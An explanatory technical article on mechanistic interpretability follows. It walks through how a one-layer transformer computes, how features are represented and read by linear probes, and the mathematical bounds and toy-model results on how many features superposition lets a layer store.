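# Features, circuits and superposition: how a one-layer transformer stores many concepts in few dimensions, and what this does to a truth direction

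## What is inside a one-layer transformer, and what is a feature?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation vector. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers stand for. Large models stack many layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A one-layer model has only one of each, so we can write out its computation in full.

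In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer whose activation vectors are 128 numbers long and whose MLP has 512 units. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the MLP's 512 numbers as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 4,096 entries, the typical entry had a recognisable meaning, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64 strings. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 entries. The experimenters choose the dictionary's size, so neither figure is a count of the concepts in the model. Still, thousands of concepts cannot each have their own unit when there are only 512. To read one concept out of a model, such as whether a statement is true, we have to know how the other concepts share the space.

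### One prompt, step by step

The prompt "keep that in" usually continues with "mind" in English. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how one-layer models handle patterns like this, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each component.

**Embedding.** Every token in the vocabulary has its own column of $d$ learned numbers in a matrix $W_E$. If $e_t$ is a vector with a 1 at the place of the token in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere, the starting vector is

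$$x_t = W_E\, e_t .$$

This step is linear. The vector at "in" so far carries information about "in" and nothing about "keep".

**The residual stream.** No later component overwrites $x_t$. Each one multiplies the vector by a matrix to read from it, computes something, and adds the result back:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \text{Attn}(x)_t, \qquad x_t^{\text{out}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}}).$$

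The running sum is the residual stream. Addition is linear, so whatever one component writes stays in the sum unless another component subtracts it.

**Normalisation.** Before each read, the model rescales the vector. Layer norm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ numbers, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. RMS norm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. Most of layer norm is harmless to a linear analysis: subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and one can merge $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next matrix. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ is non-linear. It puts every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so an activation vector's length is lost to the next component while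 its direction survives. The remaining equations leave normalisation out, as Elhage and colleagues do.

**Attention.** An attention head moves information from one position to another. Its query and key matrices determine where the information comes from:

$$A_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s \le t}\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so $A_{ts}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to the earlier position $s$. In the example, suitable weights give the pair "in" and "keep" a high score, and most of the share at "in" goes to "keep". The value and output matrices determine what the head copies:

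$$\text{head}(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

$W_V$ compresses the vector at "keep" into $d_h$ numbers, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ turns those into a $d$-dimensional vector that the head adds to the stream at "in". Several heads run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The softmax is non-linear, but with the shares $A_{ts}$ held fixed, the head's output is linear in the stream.

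The split between where a head attends and what it copies causes errors. The share of attention a source token gets depends on both that token and the current token, but the content copied depends only on the source token. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw these errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

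**MLP.** The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x).$$

Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$ act as a pattern to match, and its output weights $w^{\text{out}}_u$ are the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to the match. The function $g$ is non-linear; ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear analysis stops here because $g$ prevents us from multiplying $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ into a single matrix. The non-linearity lets a neuron respond to a combination of words. For example, a neuron that passes its threshold only when the stream contains traces of both "keep" and "in" can raise the score of "mind" without raising it after "at".

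**Unembedding.** A last matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at "in" into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, so are the logits:

$$W_U x_t^{\text{out}} = W_U W_E e_t + \sum_{m}\sum_{s\le t} A^m_{ts}\, W_U W^m_O W^m_V W_E\, e_s + \sum_u n_u\, W_U w^{\text{out}}_u ,$$

with $m$ running over the heads. The score of "mind" is thus what "in" alone predicts, plus what the heads bring over from "keep" and "that", plus the contribution of each active neuron.

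### Features and their two directions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function $z_i$ that assigns a number to a text, such as whether it is a question, how positive it is, or whether it is about dogs. A feature in this sense is a property of the text, so whether a given model represents it has to be tested. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) leaned towards a narrower definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. This definition rules out arbitrary functions, but it is hard to apply to a model that is not large enough.

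Write $h$ for the activation vector at one point in the network. A model represents features linearly if

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the representation direction of feature $i$, the vector that enters the sum when the feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector would be a sum of directions for tennis, for each of the two players, for a championship match, for an event in England, for a decisive victory and so on. The features that are absent have value zero and add nothing. The features may be complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear.

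Reading a feature back takes a second vector, the probe direction $b_i$, and an inner product:

$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

The reading is correct if $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$ and the second term is zero. The second term, called interference, is what other active features add to the reading.

The probe direction $b_i$ need not equal the representation direction $a_i$, and often it should not. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose representation directions are not at right angles. Say $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A text about a happy cat, with both features at 1, has the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$. Measuring "cat" along $a_{\text{cat}}$ gives 1.6 instead of 1, because "happy" adds 0.6. Measuring it along $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -0.75)$, which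 is at right angles to $a_{\text{happy}}$, gives exactly 1. To remove all interference, each probe direction must be at right angles to the other features' representation directions, even if it then differs from its own feature's representation direction. Two features in two dimensions always have such probes unless their representation directions lie on one line. With a third feature in the same plane, no choice of probes can remove all the interference.

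The two directions also differ in trained networks. A sparse autoencoder's encoder supplies the probe directions, which detect features, and its decoder supplies the representation directions. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Researchers need $b_i$ to measure a feature and $a_i$ to steer the model, which means adding the feature to the stream to change what the model does.

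The linear form suits the architecture because every component reads the stream through a matrix, and each row of a matrix computes one inner product. If a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ equals $b_i$, the corresponding neuron receives the value of feature $i$ in a single step. The query, key and value matrices can extract it the same way. A network with several layers could decode a non-linear code over several steps, though Elhage and colleagues expect that to be inefficient. A one-layer model has few steps in which to do this, because its heads read the embeddings and its unembedding reads the final stream, each through only a rescaling and a matrix.

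The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do work like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers state it in stronger and weaker forms. The strong version, that all features a network uses are linear directions, has counterexamples, such as some language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the location in the network, the feature and the dataset for each claim. They cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello that represented the board linearly, but by each stone's owner rather than its colour. Experimenters first used linear readings to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these were right 62 to 75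 per cent of the time. When they instead read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

There may not be a single correct way to split $h$ into features. Peng and colleagues proved that if a sufficiently varied set of texts has a sparse decomposition, with few features active in each text, then any smaller dictionary that fits as exactly must use at least twice as many features on some text. They also trained autoencoders of increasing size on two large embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence for a stable core of features, though the other 30 per cent did not persist.

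### Neurons and circuits

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of axes. If we rotated the whole stream and applied the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it, the model would behave identically, but every coordinate would mean something else. So it makes no sense to ask whether each feature has its own neuron in the residual stream. The MLP does have a privileged basis, because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation before $g$ changes the result. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

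A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, but many do not. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

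Training can produce superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and this is one cause of neurons that respond to several contexts. Bricken and colleagues found that the usual training objective for language models also favours such neurons, even where only one neuron can be active at a time. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token correctly and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

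Polysemantic neurons matter because they obscure circuits. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, one circuit builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. In the one-layer transformer, some weights match "in" with "keep", and others use "keep" to raise the score for "mind". Together these weights form a circuit, and Elhage and colleagues call its two parts the query-key and output-value circuits. We can state what a weight means when it has a single feature at each end. But if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

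### Linear probes and AUC

Researchers seldom know $b_i$ in advance, so they estimate it with a linear probe. They collect activation vectors for texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a vector $b$ and an offset $c$ so that $\langle b, h\rangle + c$ predicts the label on texts not used in the fitting. The probe's accuracy depends on the threshold set between the two classes.

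AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.9 and −0.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but with the sign reversed.

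A linear probe can succeed by picking up a minor direction in activations that mostly vary with other things. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with data generated from two hidden variables and passed through networks with random, untrained weights. Once such a network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The networks differed in how well the variables predicted the activations. At a width of 1,024, the variables explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the untrained network and 99 per cent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The experiments use synthetic data and vision models, but the mathematical argument applies to any sufficiently rich set of activations.

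A probe also does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a representation forms as separate from the claim that the model uses it. A probe can support the claim about formation. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation vector along the direction in question, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as expected.

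## How many features fit in a space of d dimensions?

Features can share a space without interfering if their directions are all at right angles to each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Suppose nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ satisfy $c_1a_1 + \dots + c_ma_m = 0$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $a_i$ gives $c_i\lVert a_i\rVert^2 = 0$, so every $c_i$ is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. For example, a 512-dimensional space can hold 512 features without any overlap, but a 513th has to overlap with at least one of them.

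### Nearly orthogonal directions

Suppose we accept small overlaps, say inner products between −0.3 and 0.3 for vectors of length 1, which allows angles from about 73 to 107 degrees. In a plane, we can still fit only two vectors, because among any three lines through a point, two are at most 60 degrees apart, which is an overlap of at least 0.5. In a space with a large number of dimensions d, we can fit many more than d vectors.

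Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which picks the directions at random. Toss a coin for each coordinate of each vector and set it to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Every vector then has length 1, and the inner product of two of them is the average of $d$ random signs. Such averages are rarely far from zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, gives

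$$\Pr\big(|\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

Among $m$ vectors there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is below $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If $m$ is at most $e^{d\mu^2/4}$, this chance is less than 1, so some outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair. For $d = 512$ and $\mu = 0.3$, the formula allows about 100,000 directions. Doubling $d$ squares this number, so 1,024 dimensions have room for about 10 billion.

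The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma generalizes this fact. It states that a linear map can take any $N$ points from a high-dimensional space into one with on the order of $\log N/\epsilon^2$ dimensions while changing the distances between them by at most a small factor, set by $\epsilon$. If the points are the origin and $m$ orthogonal unit vectors, the mapped vectors are still nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues cited the lemma as a reason to think superposition is plausible. However, the lemma concerns pairs of directions, and a text activates many features at once.

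### The interference from k active features

With the probe directions scaled so that $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$, the error in reading feature $i$ is the interference from the other features in $S$, the set of features active in the text:

$$\langle b_i, h\rangle - z_i = \sum_{j\in S,\; j\neq i} z_j\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle .$$

The error on one reading thus depends on how many features are active and how much their representation directions overlap with $b_i$, but not on how many features the model could represent in total.

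To estimate its size, take random unit vectors as representation directions and let each feature's probe direction equal its representation direction. Rotate the axes so that $b_i$ lies along the first one. The overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is now the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, with either sign equally likely. When $k$ other features of size 1 are active, $k$ such terms add up. Because their signs are random they partly cancel, and their variances add to $k/d$. The typical interference is therefore

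$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With 20 active features, the typical interference is about 0.20 at $d = 512$. Many attention heads copy information through a 64-dimensional subspace, where the interference is about 0.56. A fully present feature has a reading of 1, so interference of 0.20 is tolerable for most purposes, but 0.56 is not.

Even at $d = 512$, interference can cause errors when many features are read together. Suppose later components treat a feature as present if its reading exceeds one half. That threshold is about 2.5 times the typical interference, and by the normal approximation an absent feature exceeds it 0.6 per cent of the time. If the model has 4,096 features, about 23 absent ones will be read as present in a typical text, which is more than the 20 that are actually present. At $d = 64$, the number is about 750. Normalisation does not help, because it rescales the signal and the interference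 by the same factor.

Could a careful arrangement do much better than a random one? On average over all pairs of features, it cannot. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that for any choice of representation and probe directions with $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$, the mean squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)},$$

which is close to $1/d$ when features far outnumber dimensions. The proof puts all the overlaps into an $m \times m$ matrix. This matrix has ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most $d$, and a matrix of that kind must have squared entries that total at least $m^2/d$. The diagonal supplies only $m$ of that, so the rest has to be interference. When they measured random directions, the mean squared overlap was within 0.05 per cent of this floor. A model can still choose which pairs overlap, and overlap between two features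 that never occur together costs nothing.

### Recovery with a non-linear decoder

Interference corrupts a reading made with a single inner product, but the feature values may still be recoverable. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the list is the vector $z$ of feature values, and the measurements are the $d$ coordinates of $h = Az$, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the representation directions.

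If $m$ exceeds $d$, infinitely many vectors $z'$ satisfy $Az' = h$, but usually only one of them is sparse. If two different vectors with $k$ nonzero entries each gave the same $h$, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would map it to zero. This cannot happen if every set of $2k$ representation directions is linearly independent, which is true of random directions when $d$ is at least $2k$.

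Finding the sparse solution is harder than knowing that it is unique. There are more than $10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 4,096, so no decoder can try them all. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, avoid this search by taking, among all $z'$ with $Az' = h$, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can find it efficiently by linear programming. If the measurements are random and outnumber the nonzero entries by a logarithmic factor, the method returns exactly the right vector with very high probability. Their main theorem extends the method to vectors whose entries shrink steadily without reaching zero. Such vectors are probably a closer match to language, where many features may be faintly present.

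Later work sharpened the count to

$$d = O\big(k\log(m/k)\big),$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times", and one well-chosen $A$ serves for every $z$ with at most $k$ active features. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that no decoder can get by with substantially fewer, if small deviations from exact sparsity are to cause only small errors. Their argument for a fixed matrix compares volumes. Choose a large collection of $k$-sparse vectors that differ from one another in many places, and surround each with a small ball of perturbed versions. A decoder that tolerates perturbations has to tell the balls apart, so their images in $d$ dimensions cannot overlap. All the images must also fit inside the image of one larger ball. The number of small balls that fit grows only exponentially with $d$, while the number of sparse vectors to be distinguished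 is about $(m/k)$ raised to a multiple of $k$. Taking logarithms gives $k\log(m/k)$.

These results require more than small overlaps between pairs of directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are spread as evenly as three directions in a plane can be, but they sum to zero. A text in which all three features are equally active therefore has the same activation vector as a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

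### Recovery with a single inner product

The next component of a transformer does not solve a linear program; it reads the stream through inner products. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a model needs if it must read every feature this way. They define $d(m,k,\epsilon)$ as the smallest $d$ for which some representation directions and some probe directions satisfy

$$|\langle b_i, h\rangle - z_i| < \epsilon \quad\text{for every feature } i$$

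whenever at most $k$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The same directions have to work for every possible combination of $k$ features. They proved that

$$d(m,k,\epsilon) = O_\epsilon\big(k^2\log m\big) \quad\text{and}\quad d(m,k,\epsilon) = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac mk\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times" and the subscript indicates that the constant depends on $\epsilon$. The two bounds nearly coincide. For a fixed $k$ the number of features can still grow exponentially with $d$, so linear reading is compatible with a great deal of superposition. What it limits is the number of features active at once. Doubling $k$ roughly doubles the dimensions needed with a non-linear decoder and roughly quadruples them with a linear one.

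**The upper bound** follows from the random directions described above. If each probe direction equals its representation direction and every overlap is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, the total interference from at most $k$ active features stays below $\epsilon$, even when all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions achieve overlaps below $\mu$ when the number of dimensions is on the order of $\log m/\mu^2$. Substituting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ gives $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$.

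**The lower bound** is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every choice of representation and probe directions, including those in which the two differ. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all overlaps $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the features to be read accurately, and its rank cannot exceed $d$. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed $\epsilon/k$.

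One such entry is not enough for a contradiction, since a single interfering feature adds little. But Alon's theorem applies to every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features, so each group contains an interfering pair. These pairs form a graph with a point for every feature and a line between any two that interfere. Since every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many lines, so some feature has a probe direction that overlaps noticeably with the representation directions of at least $2k$ others. At least half of these overlaps have the same sign. A text in which $k$ features from that half are active produces a total interference above $\epsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that every reading is accurate.

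The lower bound requires $m$ to exceed $5k^3/\epsilon^2$, a condition that matters for small models. With 20 active features and an allowed error of one half, the threshold is 160,000 features. Below that threshold the theorem gives no lower bound, and the construction behind the upper bound can be useless. For 4,096 features, that construction needs about 53,000 dimensions, while 4,096 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own axis.

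Garg and colleagues also consider probes that only have to detect whether a feature is present, each with its own threshold, rather than recover an accurate value. For $k$ below $\sqrt m$, the lower bound stays the same up to constants, including the factor $k^2$. So adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU after the inner product does not substantially raise the number of features that a layer can read reliably in every case. It can still reduce the average error by cutting off small false readings, as it does in the ReLU toy models of superposition.

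### Which directions have to be orthogonal

The error formula contains only the products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, so a feature's representation direction must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probe directions, but need not be nearly orthogonal to their representation directions.

The "cat" and "happy" features from the previous section are the two-dimensional case. Their representation directions are only 53 degrees apart, yet the probe for "cat" is exact. A probe for "happy" along $(0, 1.25)$, at right angles to the representation direction of "cat", is also exact.

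Garg and colleagues extend the picture to large numbers of features with a simple construction. Start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and two further ones, $a^*$ and $b^*$, that are nearly orthogonal to all of these and to each other. Then set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^* .$$

Linear reading still works because the product $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is still close to $\langle c_i, c_j\rangle$, since each added vector is nearly orthogonal to the vectors it is multiplied with. But the cosine similarity between any two representation directions is now about $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$, which is 0.9 for $\lambda = 3$. The same holds for any two probe directions, while the similarity between a feature's representation direction and its probe direction is only 0.1.

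In this arrangement, keeping the small leftover overlaps under control multiplies the number of dimensions in the proof by $(1+\lambda)^4$, which is 256 for $\lambda = 3$. The vectors also have to be longer than 1, and a long probe direction amplifies any noise in the activations. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two directions nearly coincide and different features are nearly orthogonal, as in the familiar picture. A high cosine similarity between two representation directions in a trained model therefore does not prove that the two features interfere. Testing for interference requires comparing each representation direction with the other feature's probe direction.

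### The worst case and the typical case

The factor $k^2$ comes from requiring accuracy for every combination of $k$ features, including the most damaging one. With a million random feature directions in 512 dimensions and one probe direction, a typical set of 20 active features produces interference of about 0.20. If the active features are the 20 that overlap most with the probe, each contributes about 0.19 with the same sign, and the total is about 3.8, nearly four times the reading from a single feature the probe is meant to detect. When all the contributions have the same sign, their total grows in proportion to $k$, so each overlap must stay below $\epsilon/k$. Since overlaps shrink only as $1/\sqrt d$, $d$ must grow as $k^2$. When the signs are mixed, the interference scales as $\sqrt{k/d}$, so it stays constant if $d$ grows in proportion to $k$.

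Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns the second estimate into a theorem. Fix any set of at most $k$ active features, with values between −1 and 1, and then draw the representation directions at random. If there is no other noise and

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error on every one of the $m$ readings is below $\epsilon$. The proof first bounds the chance that the interference on a single reading exceeds $\epsilon$ by $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/(2k)}$, and then adds up this chance over all $m$ features. The addition is the source of the logarithm: the more features there are, the more opportunities for one of them to be misread.

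The two guarantees differ greatly in practice. For a million features, 20 of them active, and an allowed error of one half, Vompa's condition shows that about 3,100 dimensions are enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. With the construction of Garg and colleagues, about 88,000 are enough to cover every combination. Neither figure is known to be the smallest possible, but the ratio between them reflects the extra factor of $k$.

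Vompa also simulated the random case, with 40,000 trials for each combination of active features (up to 24), total features (512 to 4,096) and dimensions (64 to 512). A normal approximation to the interference predicted the observed failure rates better as failures became rarer. So at a given width, the estimate $\sqrt{k/d}$ is a sound guide to when reading starts to fail, provided the directions are random.

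The theorem fixes the active set first and draws the random directions second, so its guarantee does not cover a set picked after inspecting the directions. The guarantee does extend to random texts if the features that occur together in them have no systematic relation to the directions. Random directions then fail, on average, on at most a fraction $\delta$ of texts. The lack of such a relation is a substantial assumption for a trained model, because training sets the directions using the same texts in which the features occur together, and it may give related features similar directions. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December" as a pair whose overlap could help reading, since each makes the other more likely, and "Christmas in July" as a case in which the model would have to keep them apart. Vompa therefore calls the connection between the theorem and the mechanics of language models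 speculative.

If the activation vector contains random noise besides the features, the variance of the noise adds to that of the interference. For a given allowed error, the more noise there is, the fewer features can be active at once.

### What training finds

These results describe what some set of directions could do, but they don't show whether training finds such a set. Shi and colleagues point out that the geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements without predicting which one training will produce. The results also count only the features that a layer can hold, and computing a feature from others takes additional resources.

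By the simplest measure, the arrangement of directions in trained models is close to random but measurably different. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices: 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices from one model. They treated the columns as representation directions, computed the best possible linear probe for each, and compared the remaining mean squared overlap with the theoretical minimum. The overlap exceeded this minimum by 0.55 to 20 per cent in the 40 trained matrices, but by at most 0.05 per cent in random matrices of the same shapes.

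To check whether fitting the autoencoders caused the additional overlap, they trained autoencoders by the same recipe on a model and on a copy of it with random weights. In all 10 pairs of layers, the overlap for the random copy was within 0.7 per cent of the floor, so the additional overlap reflects something the model learned. It need not be a defect, because the measure gives equal weight to every pair of directions, while the interference in actual texts depends on which features are active together. A model could lower that interference by placing its unavoidable overlaps between features that are seldom active together.

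## When does training put features in superposition?

Geometry limits how many features can share a space, but the data and the loss determine whether training makes them share it. Researchers can check this directly only in a network whose features they already know. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built one small enough to analyse by hand, and most later theory of superposition starts from it.

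### The toy model

The input $x$ lists the values of $m$ features. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $m$, and the transpose of the same matrix reads the features back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

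Column $i$ of $W$ is the representation direction $a_i$. Because $W^\top$ does the reading, $a_i$ is also the feature's probe direction. The bias $b$ is a list of numbers, one per feature, that shifts each reading before the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2 .$$

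Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance in an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

In one demonstration, the model had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it learned to store the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. At sparsity $S = 0.8$, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and left out the fifth. At $S = 0.9$, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger test with 20 features and five dimensions, a version of the model without the ReLU stored only the five most important features, however sparse the data.

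### Feature benefit against interference

To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert a_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\langle a_j, a_i\rangle^2 .$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the model lowers it by giving more features a direction of length 1. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this gain the feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference. In a linear model, each feature beyond the first $d$ adds at least as much interference as benefit. The matrix $W^\top W$ has a rank of at most $d$, so the output can follow the input along only $d$ independent directions. The best linear model therefore keeps the $d$ directions that reduce the loss most, as principal component analysis does. When features are independent and equally sparse, these are the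 directions of the $d$ most important features.

The ReLU changes the second sum. If features are sparse enough, most inputs that matter have just one active feature. When that feature has the value 1, the loss, added up over the choice of active feature, is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\lVert a_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}\big(\langle a_j,a_i\rangle + b_j\big)^2 ,$$

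where $b_j$ is feature $j$'s entry in the bias. Suppose the active feature gives an absent feature a negative reading. The ReLU turns this into zero, which is the correct value, so negative overlaps cost nothing. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, because it pushes them below zero too.

The bias also distorts correct readings. In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, which gives an overlap of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes the false reading but lowers the correct one from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can compensate for this. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a fully active feature again reads 1 and its neighbours read 0, but a feature with a value of 0.5 reads only 0.28. The trained models used a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors, so some interference remained.

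### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, with each feature active with probability $p = 1 - S$. The model can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$.

If the model drops a feature, its best constant guess is the feature's mean, $p/2$, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance. A uniform number between 0 and 1 has a mean square of $1/3$, so the cost is

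$$\frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

With opposite directions, the stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and with no bias the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active and $x_1$ is the larger, the first output is $x_1 - x_2$ and the second is 0, so each is too low by $x_2$. The squared errors add up to twice the square of the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform numbers has a mean square of $1/6$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the cost is

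$$p^2\cdot 2\cdot\frac16 = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

Sharing a dimension between two features gives a lower loss than dropping one of them whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 0.05$, the loss is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.0160 with dropping, so sharing has about a nineteenth of the loss. A dropped feature causes an error every time it is active, but a shared dimension causes one only when both features are active, and for rare features $p^2$ is far smaller than $p$.

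Without the ReLU, sharing does no better than dropping a feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear reading of $h$ can recover the difference between the two features but not their sum, and losing the sum adds at least $p/3 - p^2/4$ to the loss.

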